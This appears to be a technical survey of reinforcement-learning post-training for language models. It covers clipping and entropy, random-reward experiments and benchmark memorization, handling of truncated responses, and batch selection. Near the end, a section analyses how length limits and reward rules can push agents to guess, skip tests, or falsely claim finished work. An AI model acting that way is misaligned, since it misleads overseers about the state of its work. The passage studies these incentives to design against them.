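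*DAPO* connects this to *entropy collapse*, a rapid fall in entropy early in training. In initial runs with PPO and GRPO, the sampled responses to some problems became nearly identical. Such groups give GRPO little training signal because their rewards rarely differ. The tokens clipped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which fits the suspicion that the limit was holding back unlikely tokens.

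*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact account. A token's surprise is $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability, and entropy is the average surprise over all the tokens the model might write next. To a first approximation, rewarding a token that is less surprising than this average lowers entropy, and rewarding one that is more surprising raises it. Punishing a token has the opposite effect.

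If a model writes one token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 at some position, their surprises are about 0.11 and 2.30, and the entropy is about 0.33. Rewarding the first token lowers the entropy, and rewarding the second raises it. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events during the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found that most were on low-probability tokens. The upper limit therefore tends to remove rewards for rare tokens, which would have raised entropy, while the lower limit tends to remove punishments of rare tokens, which would have lowered it.

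*DAPO* addresses this problem with Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. This difference compounds over batches, so reaching 0.5 would take 16 batches instead of 22. After the change, entropy stayed higher and responses became more diverse. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 36% to 38%, though the gain might have differed if the team had added its techniques in another order. The team kept the lower limit because loosening it would let training push rare tokens to a probability of almost zero, after which the sampler would hardly ever try them again.

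### Tests of the two limits

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified model that the lower clipping limit increases entropy and the upper limit decreases it. The proof depends on one token having most of the probability at each position, which is usually the case in language models. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. In a network with untrained weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly across tokens, clipping did not shift entropy in either direction.

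They also isolated the effect in a real model, Qwen2.5-3B. After one ordinary update, they copied the entire state of the training run, including the optimizer's memory and the order of the data, and made the second update four ways: with no clipping, with only the upper limit, with only the lower limit, and with both. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. Since nothing else differed between the copies, this is good evidence that clipping itself causes the change. The upper limit had more than twice the effect of the lower one, which explains why equal limits don't cancel out.

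Over a whole run, the limits affected the variety of a model's answers more than its average accuracy. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times in each of three settings and sampled 32 answers to each problem in four mathematics benchmarks:

| Setting | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
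| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Without the upper limit, the model solved more of the problems at least once but was no more reliable on a single attempt. Results varied between runs by a few points, so the drop from removing the lower limit is less certain than the gain from removing the upper one. In a search over 15 combinations of limits with the 3-billion-parameter model, higher entropy was also associated with more problems solved at least once, but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

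A user who asks for one answer would hardly notice this. It matters more for further training, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a hard problem until at least one rollout in the group succeeds.

Clipping is only one cause of entropy collapse. In Park and colleagues' experiments with correct rewards, entropy fell even without the upper clipping limit, because a model becomes more certain as it learns which answers are right. Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed quickly when they trained only on correct responses and stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones. They consider adjusting the clipping limits a coarse tool because it affects only some rare tokens. Their method estimates how much each token's update will change entropy and gives less weight to updates with a very large effect.

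### Clipping the weight, or the whole response

Two later methods change the clipping rule. The Chinese company MiniMax introduced CISPO in 2025 with its reasoning model MiniMax-M1. MiniMax argued that ordinary clipping drops the rare tokens that begin a self-correction, such as "wait". These tokens are unlikely in a base model, so their ratios pass the limit after a few updates, and they get no further reinforcement from that batch.

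CISPO limits the weight of a token's gradient instead of removing the gradient. For a token with a positive advantage, the update uses

$$\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

and treats the first factor as a fixed number. Suppose a token had probability 0.01 when the sampler wrote it and now has 0.015, a ratio of 1.5. With no clipping its gradient has a weight of 1.5. GRPO with a limit of 0.2 gives it a weight of 0, and CISPO with the same limit gives it 1.2. The token can therefore keep climbing for as long as the team trains on the batch. This protects rare words but gives up part of what clipping was for, since the rule no longer removes the incentive to move far from the old policy. It also helps only if the protected words are worth having, which Liu and colleagues' results on self-reflection leave in doubt.

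GSPO, the method from Alibaba's Qwen team that clips whole responses, replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean:

$$s_i=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/|y_i|}$$

If $s_i$, the geometric mean of the token ratios, passes the limit in the direction the advantage favours, every token in the response loses its gradient. In a 1,000-token response with a positive advantage, where one token has a ratio of 1.5 and the rest have 1, GRPO drops only that token. GSPO keeps it unless the limit is extremely tight, because $s_i$ is only about 1.0004. If all 1,000 tokens have a ratio of 1.01, GRPO drops nothing, but $s_i$ is 1.01, so GSPO drops the whole response if its limit is below 0.01. Averages like these would almost never exceed a limit of 0.2, so GSPO needs much narrower limits, and each clipped response removes a lot of text at once. Combined with division by length,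 this can lead GSPO to favour short answers.

The mean is useful where single-token ratios are erratic, as they can be in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a small update can change which ones. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) credits GSPO with stopping the training collapse that token-level ratios cause in these models.

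CISPO keeps rare tokens in the update, while GSPO prevents a single token's noisy ratio from determining what gets clipped. Under GSPO, a rare self-correcting word stays in the update for most responses, but when a response passes the limit, GSPO drops the whole response, including that word.

### Better scores from random rewards

Clipping became part of a larger dispute when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, by giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal chances. GRPO training with these random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding particular wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding any response that put an answer in the required box by 13.8.

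Random rewards should teach a model nothing. A correct response is as likely to get a negative advantage as a positive one, and over many samples the pushes cancel. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describe the strength of the learning signal as

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. (These are not importance ratios.) A coin flip makes both 0.5, so $J$ is zero. Most of the experiments in the survey fit the formula. In one, a team reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50%, where the signal vanishes, it learned nothing.

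The gains in *Spurious Rewards* also depended on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly showed no improvement or got worse when the reward carried no information about correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller relative of the main model, improved with random rewards only after about 100 steps. Any explanation of the main model's large gain also has to explain why many other models didn't improve.

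### Did clipping amplify existing habits?

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a bias in clipping. Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally often and by equal amounts. These pushes cancel while the token's ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, and below 0.8 it does the reverse. On average, clipping therefore moves the token's probability back toward its value when the token was sampled.

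For very likely tokens, clipping limits only decreases in probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two tokens. One starts at a probability of 0.5, and clipping holds it between about 0.4 and 0.6. The other starts at 0.85, which puts its upper limit at 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits this token's increases. Over many batches, this should make the model more likely to do whatever it already did with high probability.

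For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python code in its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. The share of MATH-500 answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with uninformative rewards. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without it. Shao and colleagues also got higher accuracy when they induced more code directly, by changing the prompt or rewarding code, so the habit probably helps this model.

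The rise in code can't explain the whole gain. If code answers and other answers had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a complete switch to code would have added only 11.5. Roughly half of the 21.4 points must have come from answers of the same kind becoming more accurate. The rise in code is also a poor test of the clipping explanation, because anything that made the model more consistent could have produced it.

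The result still matters for safety because a habit became much more common without being rewarded. That habit was harmless, but if clipping does amplify whatever is already likely, an unwanted habit could spread the same way, though the experiments did not test this.

### Was the test in the training data?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen MATH-500. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was newer than the Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed no problems exactly and answered 2% correctly. This difference is hard to explain without memorization.

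The results on other benchmarks in *Spurious Rewards* fit this account. Random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study, the flawed rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Wu and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems.

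Wu and colleagues then used a program to generate random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. They trained the model on 700 problems and validated it on another 300, once with five-step calculations and once with ten-step ones. With accurate rewards, the model's average score rose above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and any improvement was marginal, mostly disappearing on the ten-step problems.

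This shows that random rewards do not improve mathematical ability in general, but it doesn't establish that memory caused the gain on MATH-500, because the two tests differ in other ways. For example, writing code that the model can't run may not help much with long decimal arithmetic. A more direct test would compare the gain on MATH-500 problems that the model can complete from memory with the gain on the others.

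The experiment does not rule out the clipping explanation either. Wu and colleagues use the clipping bias to explain how training brings out memorized answers, which would be one of the things that clipping amplifies. Clipping favours the tokens of a memorized solution because they have high probabilities, while a typical probability in ten-step arithmetic is nearer 0.5.

Part of the gain may have little to do with either. Qwen's base models score much lower with the official chat template than without it, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model up to its score without the template. The 13.8-point gain from rewarding a boxed answer also suggests that the starting score understated what the model could do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examine *Spurious Rewards* among other papers, seem right to argue that training said to improve reasoning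 should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

### Runs without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenge the clipping explanation most directly, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, several times each with and without clipping, using the main training settings from *Spurious Rewards*. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. If clipping were necessary for the gain, the runs without it should not have improved.

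Clipping was also rare, affecting about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. Chen and colleagues calculate that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that the correction carries no meaningful signal.

That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs themselves because it compares the sizes of the two terms and ignores their directions. Under random rewards, the larger term points in a different direction each time and mostly cancels over many batches, while the clipping bias keeps the same direction and can eventually outweigh it. The improvement without clipping avoids this problem, but it shows only that clipping isn't necessary. Clipping could still have contributed in the original experiment.

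Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, which agrees with Park and colleagues. But accuracy could improve while entropy rose, and on a harder training set, entropy could fall without accuracy improving. Park and colleagues suggest that lower entropy may be the main effect of random rewards and may in turn affect reasoning. However, they found that random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models alike, so lower entropy alone can't explain why Qwen gained so much more.

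Chen and colleagues also argue that memorization is not the full explanation. A Llama model of 8 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved when trained with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have been trained on the MATH-500 test problems, did not improve in the same way, which shows that earlier training on the test is not enough to produce the gain. The Llama result doesn't show that the gain can occur without such training because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

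Their alternative is that strong models suffer less from random rewards. If $n_c$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct, random rewards cost the correct ones, on average, a total advantage of

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

before any rescaling. With 16 responses, this comes to 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The variance shrinks in the same proportion, which may explain why accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models. But the expression is also exactly the total advantage that correct rewards would have given those responses. Random rewards therefore leave the correct responses with an average advantage of zero, whether the model is strong or weak. The formula explains why a strong model might be harmed less, and leaves open why its accuracy should rise.

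Without clipping, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which random errors in the reward lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in training without clipping, and restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that clipping mainly protects the model from large, noisy updates.

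The size of the original gain is uncertain too. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues could not get consistent improvements from random rewards and attributed the published gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. Chen and colleagues did not reliably reproduce the gain in their own clipped runs either.

Clipping is known to affect entropy, but its effect on accuracy under random rewards is still uncertain. Memorization and the choice of prompt probably account for much of the gain on MATH-500, but the experiments don't show how much. A new clipping rule tested on a Qwen model is worth testing again with random rewards and on a second family of models, as Shao and colleagues recommend for training methods in general. If accuracy rises nearly as much with random rewards, the gain is poor evidence that the rule helps the model learn from correct rewards.

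## Cutting off long responses

Most training systems limit how many tokens a response may contain, because the whole batch has to wait for the longest responses. A system can score a response that reaches the limit unfinished as a failure, leave it out of the update, reduce rewards gradually near the limit, or pause the response and resume it after the next update. Scoring unfinished responses as failures favours methods that finish quickly, while leaving them out removes the incentive to finish. Experiments have given conflicting results about which works better, mostly, it seems, because the same limit can cut off far more responses from one model than from another.

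### Why a few long responses delay a batch

Suppose 255 of the 256 responses in a batch end after 1,000 tokens and one continues to 16,000. The sampler then needs 16,000 passes through the network instead of 1,000. A limit of 8,000 tokens would halve the number of passes while removing 3% of the batch's tokens.

The delays are worse for agents. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with Python. In their first system, responses had to wait for one another's text and tool results at every turn. Long responses also filled the processors' memory, so the sampler dropped half of the responses in progress and recomputed them later. Shang and colleagues reduced this waste without cutting off any responses, by assigning them to processors according to how much memory each had free.

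### Four treatments and one example

Suppose a model can approach a set of problems in two ways. A quick method succeeds 60% of the time and always finishes within the length limit. A careful method would succeed 90% of the time without a limit, but half of its runs exceed the limit, and those runs would have been correct as often as the rest.

If unfinished runs count as failures, a run earns its reward only by being correct and ending within the limit $L$. Training then raises

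$$\Pr(|y|\le L)\cdot\Pr(\text{correct}\mid |y|\le L)$$

The careful method scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is less than the quick one. It would score higher than the quick one if it finished more than two thirds of the time. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) deliberately uses this rule as a simple way to shorten a model's reasoning.

Overlong filtering, which *DAPO* introduced, leaves unfinished runs out of the update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reason: a penalty would also fall on correct reasoning that happened to come before the cut. If the program computes the baseline from finished runs only and does not rescale the advantages, the update follows the gradient of

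$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid |y|\le L)$$

The careful method now gets 0.9 and wins. But it would also get 0.9 if it finished only 5% of its runs, so the model gains nothing by finishing more often. It can even gain by not finishing. If the 40% of quick runs that end in a wrong answer ran past the limit instead, the quick method's score would rise from 0.6 to 1. (Some pressure to finish returns if the program counts unfinished runs as zeros in the group average before removing them, because finished runs then look better than average.)

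A graded penalty begins before the limit. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes, the reward becomes

$$r-\lambda\max\left(0,\frac{|y|-L_{\text{safe}}}{L-L_{\text{safe}}}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the length at which the penalty starts and $\lambda$ is its full size. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a safe length of 6,000 and $\lambda=0.5$, a correct answer of 7,000 tokens earns 0.75. The model gets some warning as its responses approach the limit, but a run that reaches the limit earns −0.5, which is worse than a short wrong answer.

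Coding agents allow another kind of partial reward, because tests can check the code even when the agent didn't finish its run. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, gives a reward of 0.5 to a run that solves the task but reaches a limit on context, tokens per turn, number of turns or time. Every run that fails the task gets 0. A run that solves the task and finishes earns the full reward of 1 if it uses at most $N$ tokens, and $1-\alpha\ln(n/N)$ if it uses a larger number $n$. With $\alpha=0.2$, a run that used $2N$ tokens would earn about 0.86.

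Finally, the system can pause a long response and resume it later, as Zhou and colleagues' method does. According to Gholipour and colleagues, this approach made training with contexts of 128,000 tokens practical for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The response eventually gets its proper reward, although the model generated its earlier parts with older weights. The trainer can leave those parts out of the loss, but the model then learns from only some of the response.

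| Treatment of unfinished runs | Quick method | Careful method |
|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Leave out of the update | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Graded penalty, with $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.60 | at most 0.20 |
| Half reward if the work passes its tests | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Pause and resume | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The example assumes that runs over the limit would succeed as often as the others, but in practice many of them are stuck in a loop. If none of the careful method's long runs would have succeeded, its real success rate is 0.45. Scoring those runs as failures is then accurate, and filtering them out doubles the method's apparent success rate. The best treatment therefore depends on how many of the unfinished runs would have reached a correct answer.

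### Why experiments on filtering disagree

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Nvidia on mathematics in four stages, with response limits of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each stage they started two runs from the same model, one that filtered out unfinished responses and one that gave them a negative reward.

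Filtering helped clearly at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were over the limit at the start. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the negative reward worked better:

| Benchmark | Filtered | Negative reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 45.1% | 48.0% |

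The differences on AIME could partly be noise, since Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of a single AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points. They attribute the negative reward's advantage to more concise answers, which fit within the 32,000 tokens allowed at test time. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained with the negative reward was still slightly ahead when they allowed 64,000 tokens.

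Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B. Filtering helped substantially with a limit of 8,000 tokens and much less with a limit of 20,000. Many of the responses cut off at 20,000 tokens were repeating themselves or failing to stop, while more of those cut off at 8,000 were long but sensible reasoning. This is good evidence that filtering helps when the limit interrupts useful work.

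The results in *rStar2-Agent* seem to contradict this. The limit in the first stage was only 8,000 tokens, yet filtering brought no benefit and increased the share of responses that exceeded it. Shang and colleagues suspect that many of these responses were repetitive and that, without a negative reward, training did nothing to discourage the repetition. When they scored unfinished responses as failures instead, that share still rose at times, but quickly fell again as the model adjusted.

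The difference probably arose because the models started with responses of different lengths. The AceReason model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, and its responses averaged more than 5,000 tokens before the 8,000-token stage. Shang and colleagues deliberately left reasoning out of their model's earlier training, so its responses began at about 1,000 tokens. Their model had to write about eight times its usual length to reach the limit, so a response that got cut off was more likely to have gone wrong than one from the AceReason model.

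Liu, Yang and colleagues note that the developers of Skywork-OR1, another reasoning model, saw no clear benefit from filtering at 8,000 tokens, a result that still doesn't fit with the others.

Studies also disagree about whether filtering out unfinished responses reduces repetition. In experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues, the repetitive share of unfinished responses grew after these responses were scored as failures, and filtering reduced it. They suggest that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to recognize when a response is complete. Shang and colleagues suspected that filtering lets repetition continue. The measurements may be compatible, because Liu, Liu and colleagues measured the repetitive share of unfinished responses, while Shang and colleagues measured the unfinished share of the whole batch. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, filtering made responses longer. If more non-repetitive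 responses then ran over the limit, the repetitive share would fall even if repetition did not.

A team can check whether cut-off responses were heading toward an answer or stuck in a loop by letting a sample of them continue well past the limit. If many reach a correct answer, scoring them as failures punishes useful work, and it is probably better to filter them out, pause them and resume later, or raise the limit. If nearly all of them loop, a penalty is more appropriate. The check is worth repeating during training because the length of responses changes, and so do the reasons for it.

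### Using a tight limit to shorten reasoning

Some teams set a tight limit on purpose. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and treated any response over the limit as incorrect. They tested it on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Limit during training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Average tokens per answer |
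|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before this training | 56.9% | 28.9% | 10,177 |
| 8,192 | 55.3% | 24.8% | 2,915 |
| 6,144 | 52.3% | 20.2% | 2,009 |
| 4,096 | 49.4% | 19.2% | 1,646 |

With a limit of 8,192 tokens, answers became 71% shorter and average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. For a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, answers became 56% shorter and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. For many uses, the shorter answers would be worth the small loss in accuracy.

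The average understates the loss on hard problems. The smaller model lost 4.1 points on AIME 2024 but gained slightly on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. More than 75% of its original AIME responses exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% of those on MATH-500. The limit therefore mostly penalized long reasoning on the problems that needed it.

Comparing the model with its original version also understates the loss of accuracy, because extra training on mathematics would normally have raised it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tried a gentler rule that allowed 16,384 tokens and gave a bonus of 0.5 to correct answers within a target length. With a target of 2,048 tokens, answers averaged 2,895 tokens, almost the same as with the 8,192-token limit, but accuracy was higher, at 57.1% on average and 29.2% on AIME. Much of the loss therefore came from treating long correct answers as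 wrong, which wasn't necessary to get answers this short.

Other methods shorten responses only on problems that are already easy for the model. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) trims unusually long responses only when every response in the group is correct. If the model solves a hard problem once in eight attempts, the method trims none of the eight responses, however long the correct one is.

Training can also start with a tight limit and loosen it later. DeepScaleR trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with limits of 8,000, then 16,000, then 24,000 tokens, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. Gholipour and colleagues report that this took about 3,800 processor-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 for training with the full limit from the start. The second figure is an estimate, so the experiment doesn't establish that the two approaches produce the same model.

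The AceReason experiments tested whether the short stage, with its 8,000-token limit, matters. During that stage, the model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6%, and its responses shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000. The stage looked harmful at that point, but after further training with a 16,000-token limit, this model reached 56.7%, while one that had skipped the short stage levelled off at 51.8%. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that the tight limit forced the model to learn a more compact way of reasoning, which helped once the limit was raised.

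Even a limit set only to save compute can have this effect. *PAEC* (2026) limited responses to 3,072 tokens for this reason, in experiments on a different part of the training method. About a tenth of responses exceeded the limit at the start of training, and that share fell as the model adapted. The paper acknowledges that the limit may have selected against long answers.

### Stopping responses that look lost

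A fixed limit stops every response at the same length. An alternative is to stop a response when it appears to be failing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, built such a method on PPO, which trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward. At each token, the method computes

$$g_t=\max_a\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The quantity $g_t$ is zero when the model writes its most likely token and grows when it writes an unlikely one. The sampler keeps a running average of the rescaled $g_t$ and stops the response when the average is high compared with the reward the critic predicts. The trainer then scores the response as a failure at the point where it stopped.

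With a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues' method used 22% fewer tokens than ordinary PPO and raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 71.2% to 73.2%. They also ran a control that stopped responses equally often, but at random. The control scored 42.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 45.3% for ordinary PPO and 46.3% for their method, so whether stopping responses early helps or harms accuracy depends on which ones are stopped.

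The method sometimes stops a response that would have succeeded. Gholipour and colleagues give the rate as 2.7%, and note that no other method of this kind in their survey has a published figure. The rate is low, but the errors are unlikely to be random. A response is at risk when it contains unlikely tokens and the critic predicts a low reward for it, and this could be true of an original approach to a hard problem as well as a confused one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stopping responses that could have recovered biases the objective. Delaying the rule until the critic has learned to predict rewards reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

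Another option is to stop the reasoning and ask for an answer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MATH-500 by cutting a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning short and inserting a sentence stating that it now had enough information to answer. The model kept over 90% of its correct answers with the first 75% of its reasoning, about 75% with the first 50%, and nearly 50% with the first 25%. Much of the later reasoning was therefore unnecessary on these fairly easy problems.

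Han and colleagues then included such shortened responses in training. On the Olympiad benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model became 4.6% more accurate, and its answers became 46.3% shorter. It would be worth checking whether this training also teaches the model to claim that it has enough information when it doesn't. That claim, which is in the inserted sentence, was false for more than half of the previously solved problems when only a quarter of the reasoning remained. Because the training rewards correctness, a lucky guess after the inserted sentence could reinforce the claim as well as the answer.

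Ending an agent's run early can improve learning when the run is no longer making progress. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents on five tasks that required asking questions to find a solution. Their method ends a run after several turns without progress, for example when the agent keeps asking redundant questions. Scores rose by up to 30 points and token use fell by up to 34%. They show that in PPO, a long useless ending can make good early questions look harmful, so removing it gives those questions fairer credit.

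Lack of progress is unusually easy to detect in these tasks. In ordinary agent work, a late action may decide the outcome. For example, an agent that has spent twenty turns reading code may be about to fix the bug. Gholipour and colleagues describe a method that trained a model only on the beginnings of responses and failed on tasks that depend on how the response ends.

### What a limit may teach an agent

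An agent near its limit can keep working, guess, or report that the work is unfinished. How training scores unfinished runs affects which of these earns the most reward. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, including an honest report that the work is unfinished. If unfinished runs also count as failures, a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than continuing past the limit or reporting honestly.

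Filtering creates a different incentive. Suppose 70% of the finished runs in a group are correct. Before rescaling, a wrong result has an advantage of −0.7, while a run that exceeds the limit drops out and has no effect. Guessing is then better than running past the limit only if the guess has more than a 70% chance of being right. An honest report of unfinished work ends within the limit and earns a reward of 0, so it also gets −0.7, and the agent would do better to keep going until the system cuts it off.

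One remedy is to give a small reward, such as 0.2, for an accurate report of unfinished work. If unfinished runs otherwise earn nothing, an agent with less than a 20% chance of success would do better to report than to guess. The reward has to stay small, or the agent may learn to give up on difficult tasks. These incentives follow from the reward rules alone, and measuring how strongly a real model responds to them would require experiments.

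There is some direct evidence that pressure on length reduces checking. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge computer programs. A length penalty that was always active cut the agent's median response from 17,200 tokens to 12,900 and its median number of turns from 10 to 7. Its rate of successful "hacks" (inputs that break someone else's program, not reward hacking) fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. The loss is modest, but it matters because the agent's job is to examine code.

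The developers preferred a more selective penalty. It subtracts 0.6 from a response's reward only if the response earned at least 0.9, was longer than three quarters of the best-scoring responses in its group, and at least a quarter of the group shared the top score. Failed attempts and rare successes on hard problems therefore keep their full reward. With this penalty, responses still became shorter, fewer runs timed out, and the average reward did not decline late in training as it had without the penalty.

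The evidence from mathematics is more reassuring, though less direct. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a model with one of their length-based rewards, which shortened its responses, and used another language model to label the kinds of reasoning in them. Backtracking fell from over 30% of the labelled steps to just above 10%, while the share of verification stayed about the same, so the model did not cut checking disproportionately. But because the responses were shorter, they probably contained fewer checks in total. The experiment also did not use a hard limit or an agent with tools.

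Time limits can also penalize an agent for using slow tools. In *rStar2-Agent*, code that runs too long produces a time-out message, which the model can read before trying something else. The reward still depends only on the final answer. If a system instead scored the whole run as a failure, the model would have a reason to avoid slow tools, which often include full test suites. *FrogNano* halves the reward of a successful run that reaches its time limit. Under any rule that lowers the reward for reaching a time limit, the same behaviour could earn less when the server is busy.

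An agent that rushes as its context fills up may have learned this from a training limit, but it may also be following instructions in its harness or imitating human writing about deadlines. The model would not see most limits during training unless the harness displayed the remaining budget. An agent is more likely to learn a general preference for short work from a hidden limit, while it could learn from a visible one to behave differently near the end. To separate these causes, a team could train copies of the same agent, treating unfinished runs differently for each, then count how often each copy runs its tests and how often it falsely claims to have finished its work.

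## Choosing which prompts and responses enter a batch

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of responses that all succeed or all fail. Teams discard such groups, try to predict and skip them, or generate many responses and train on only some. Asynchronous systems also select responses, often by accident, when they fill batches with whatever finishes first. Discarding a finished group with no signal barely changes the direction of training, but skipping a prompt before generation or dropping a slow response can change it.

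### How often a group teaches nothing

A group is *degenerate* when all its rollouts receive the same reward. If rewards are 1 or 0 and the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent rollouts is degenerate with probability

$$P_{\text{deg}}=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts and a success rate of one half, the chance that all eight get the same reward is under 1%. Gholipour and colleagues calculate that it reaches about 43% at a success rate of 0.9 and 66% at 0.95. Sixteen rollouts would lower those figures to 19% and 44% but would take twice the compute.

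The problem grows as the model improves. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Late in training, only about 20% of prompts produced a group with both correct and wrong answers.

It is less clear which mixed groups a model learns the most from. *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that the squared advantages in a mixed group add up to the same total whether one response is correct or half of them are. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) adds up the absolute advantages instead, and their total is largest when half the responses are correct. For eight rollouts, it is 8 with four correct and 5.3 with one correct. The paper uses this total to derive an upper limit on the gradient and concludes that evenly split prompts are the most informative. The limit doesn't establish that, because it doesn't account for what the responses contain. A model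 may learn more from a first success on a hard problem than from another success on a problem it already solves half the time.

### Discarding groups after generation

*DAPO* introduces dynamic sampling, which discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch contains the planned number of mixed groups. Without this step, the number of useful groups per batch keeps shrinking, and the gradient becomes smaller and noisier. Dynamic sampling was the last technique the team added, and it raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any technique in the sequence, though here too the order may have mattered.

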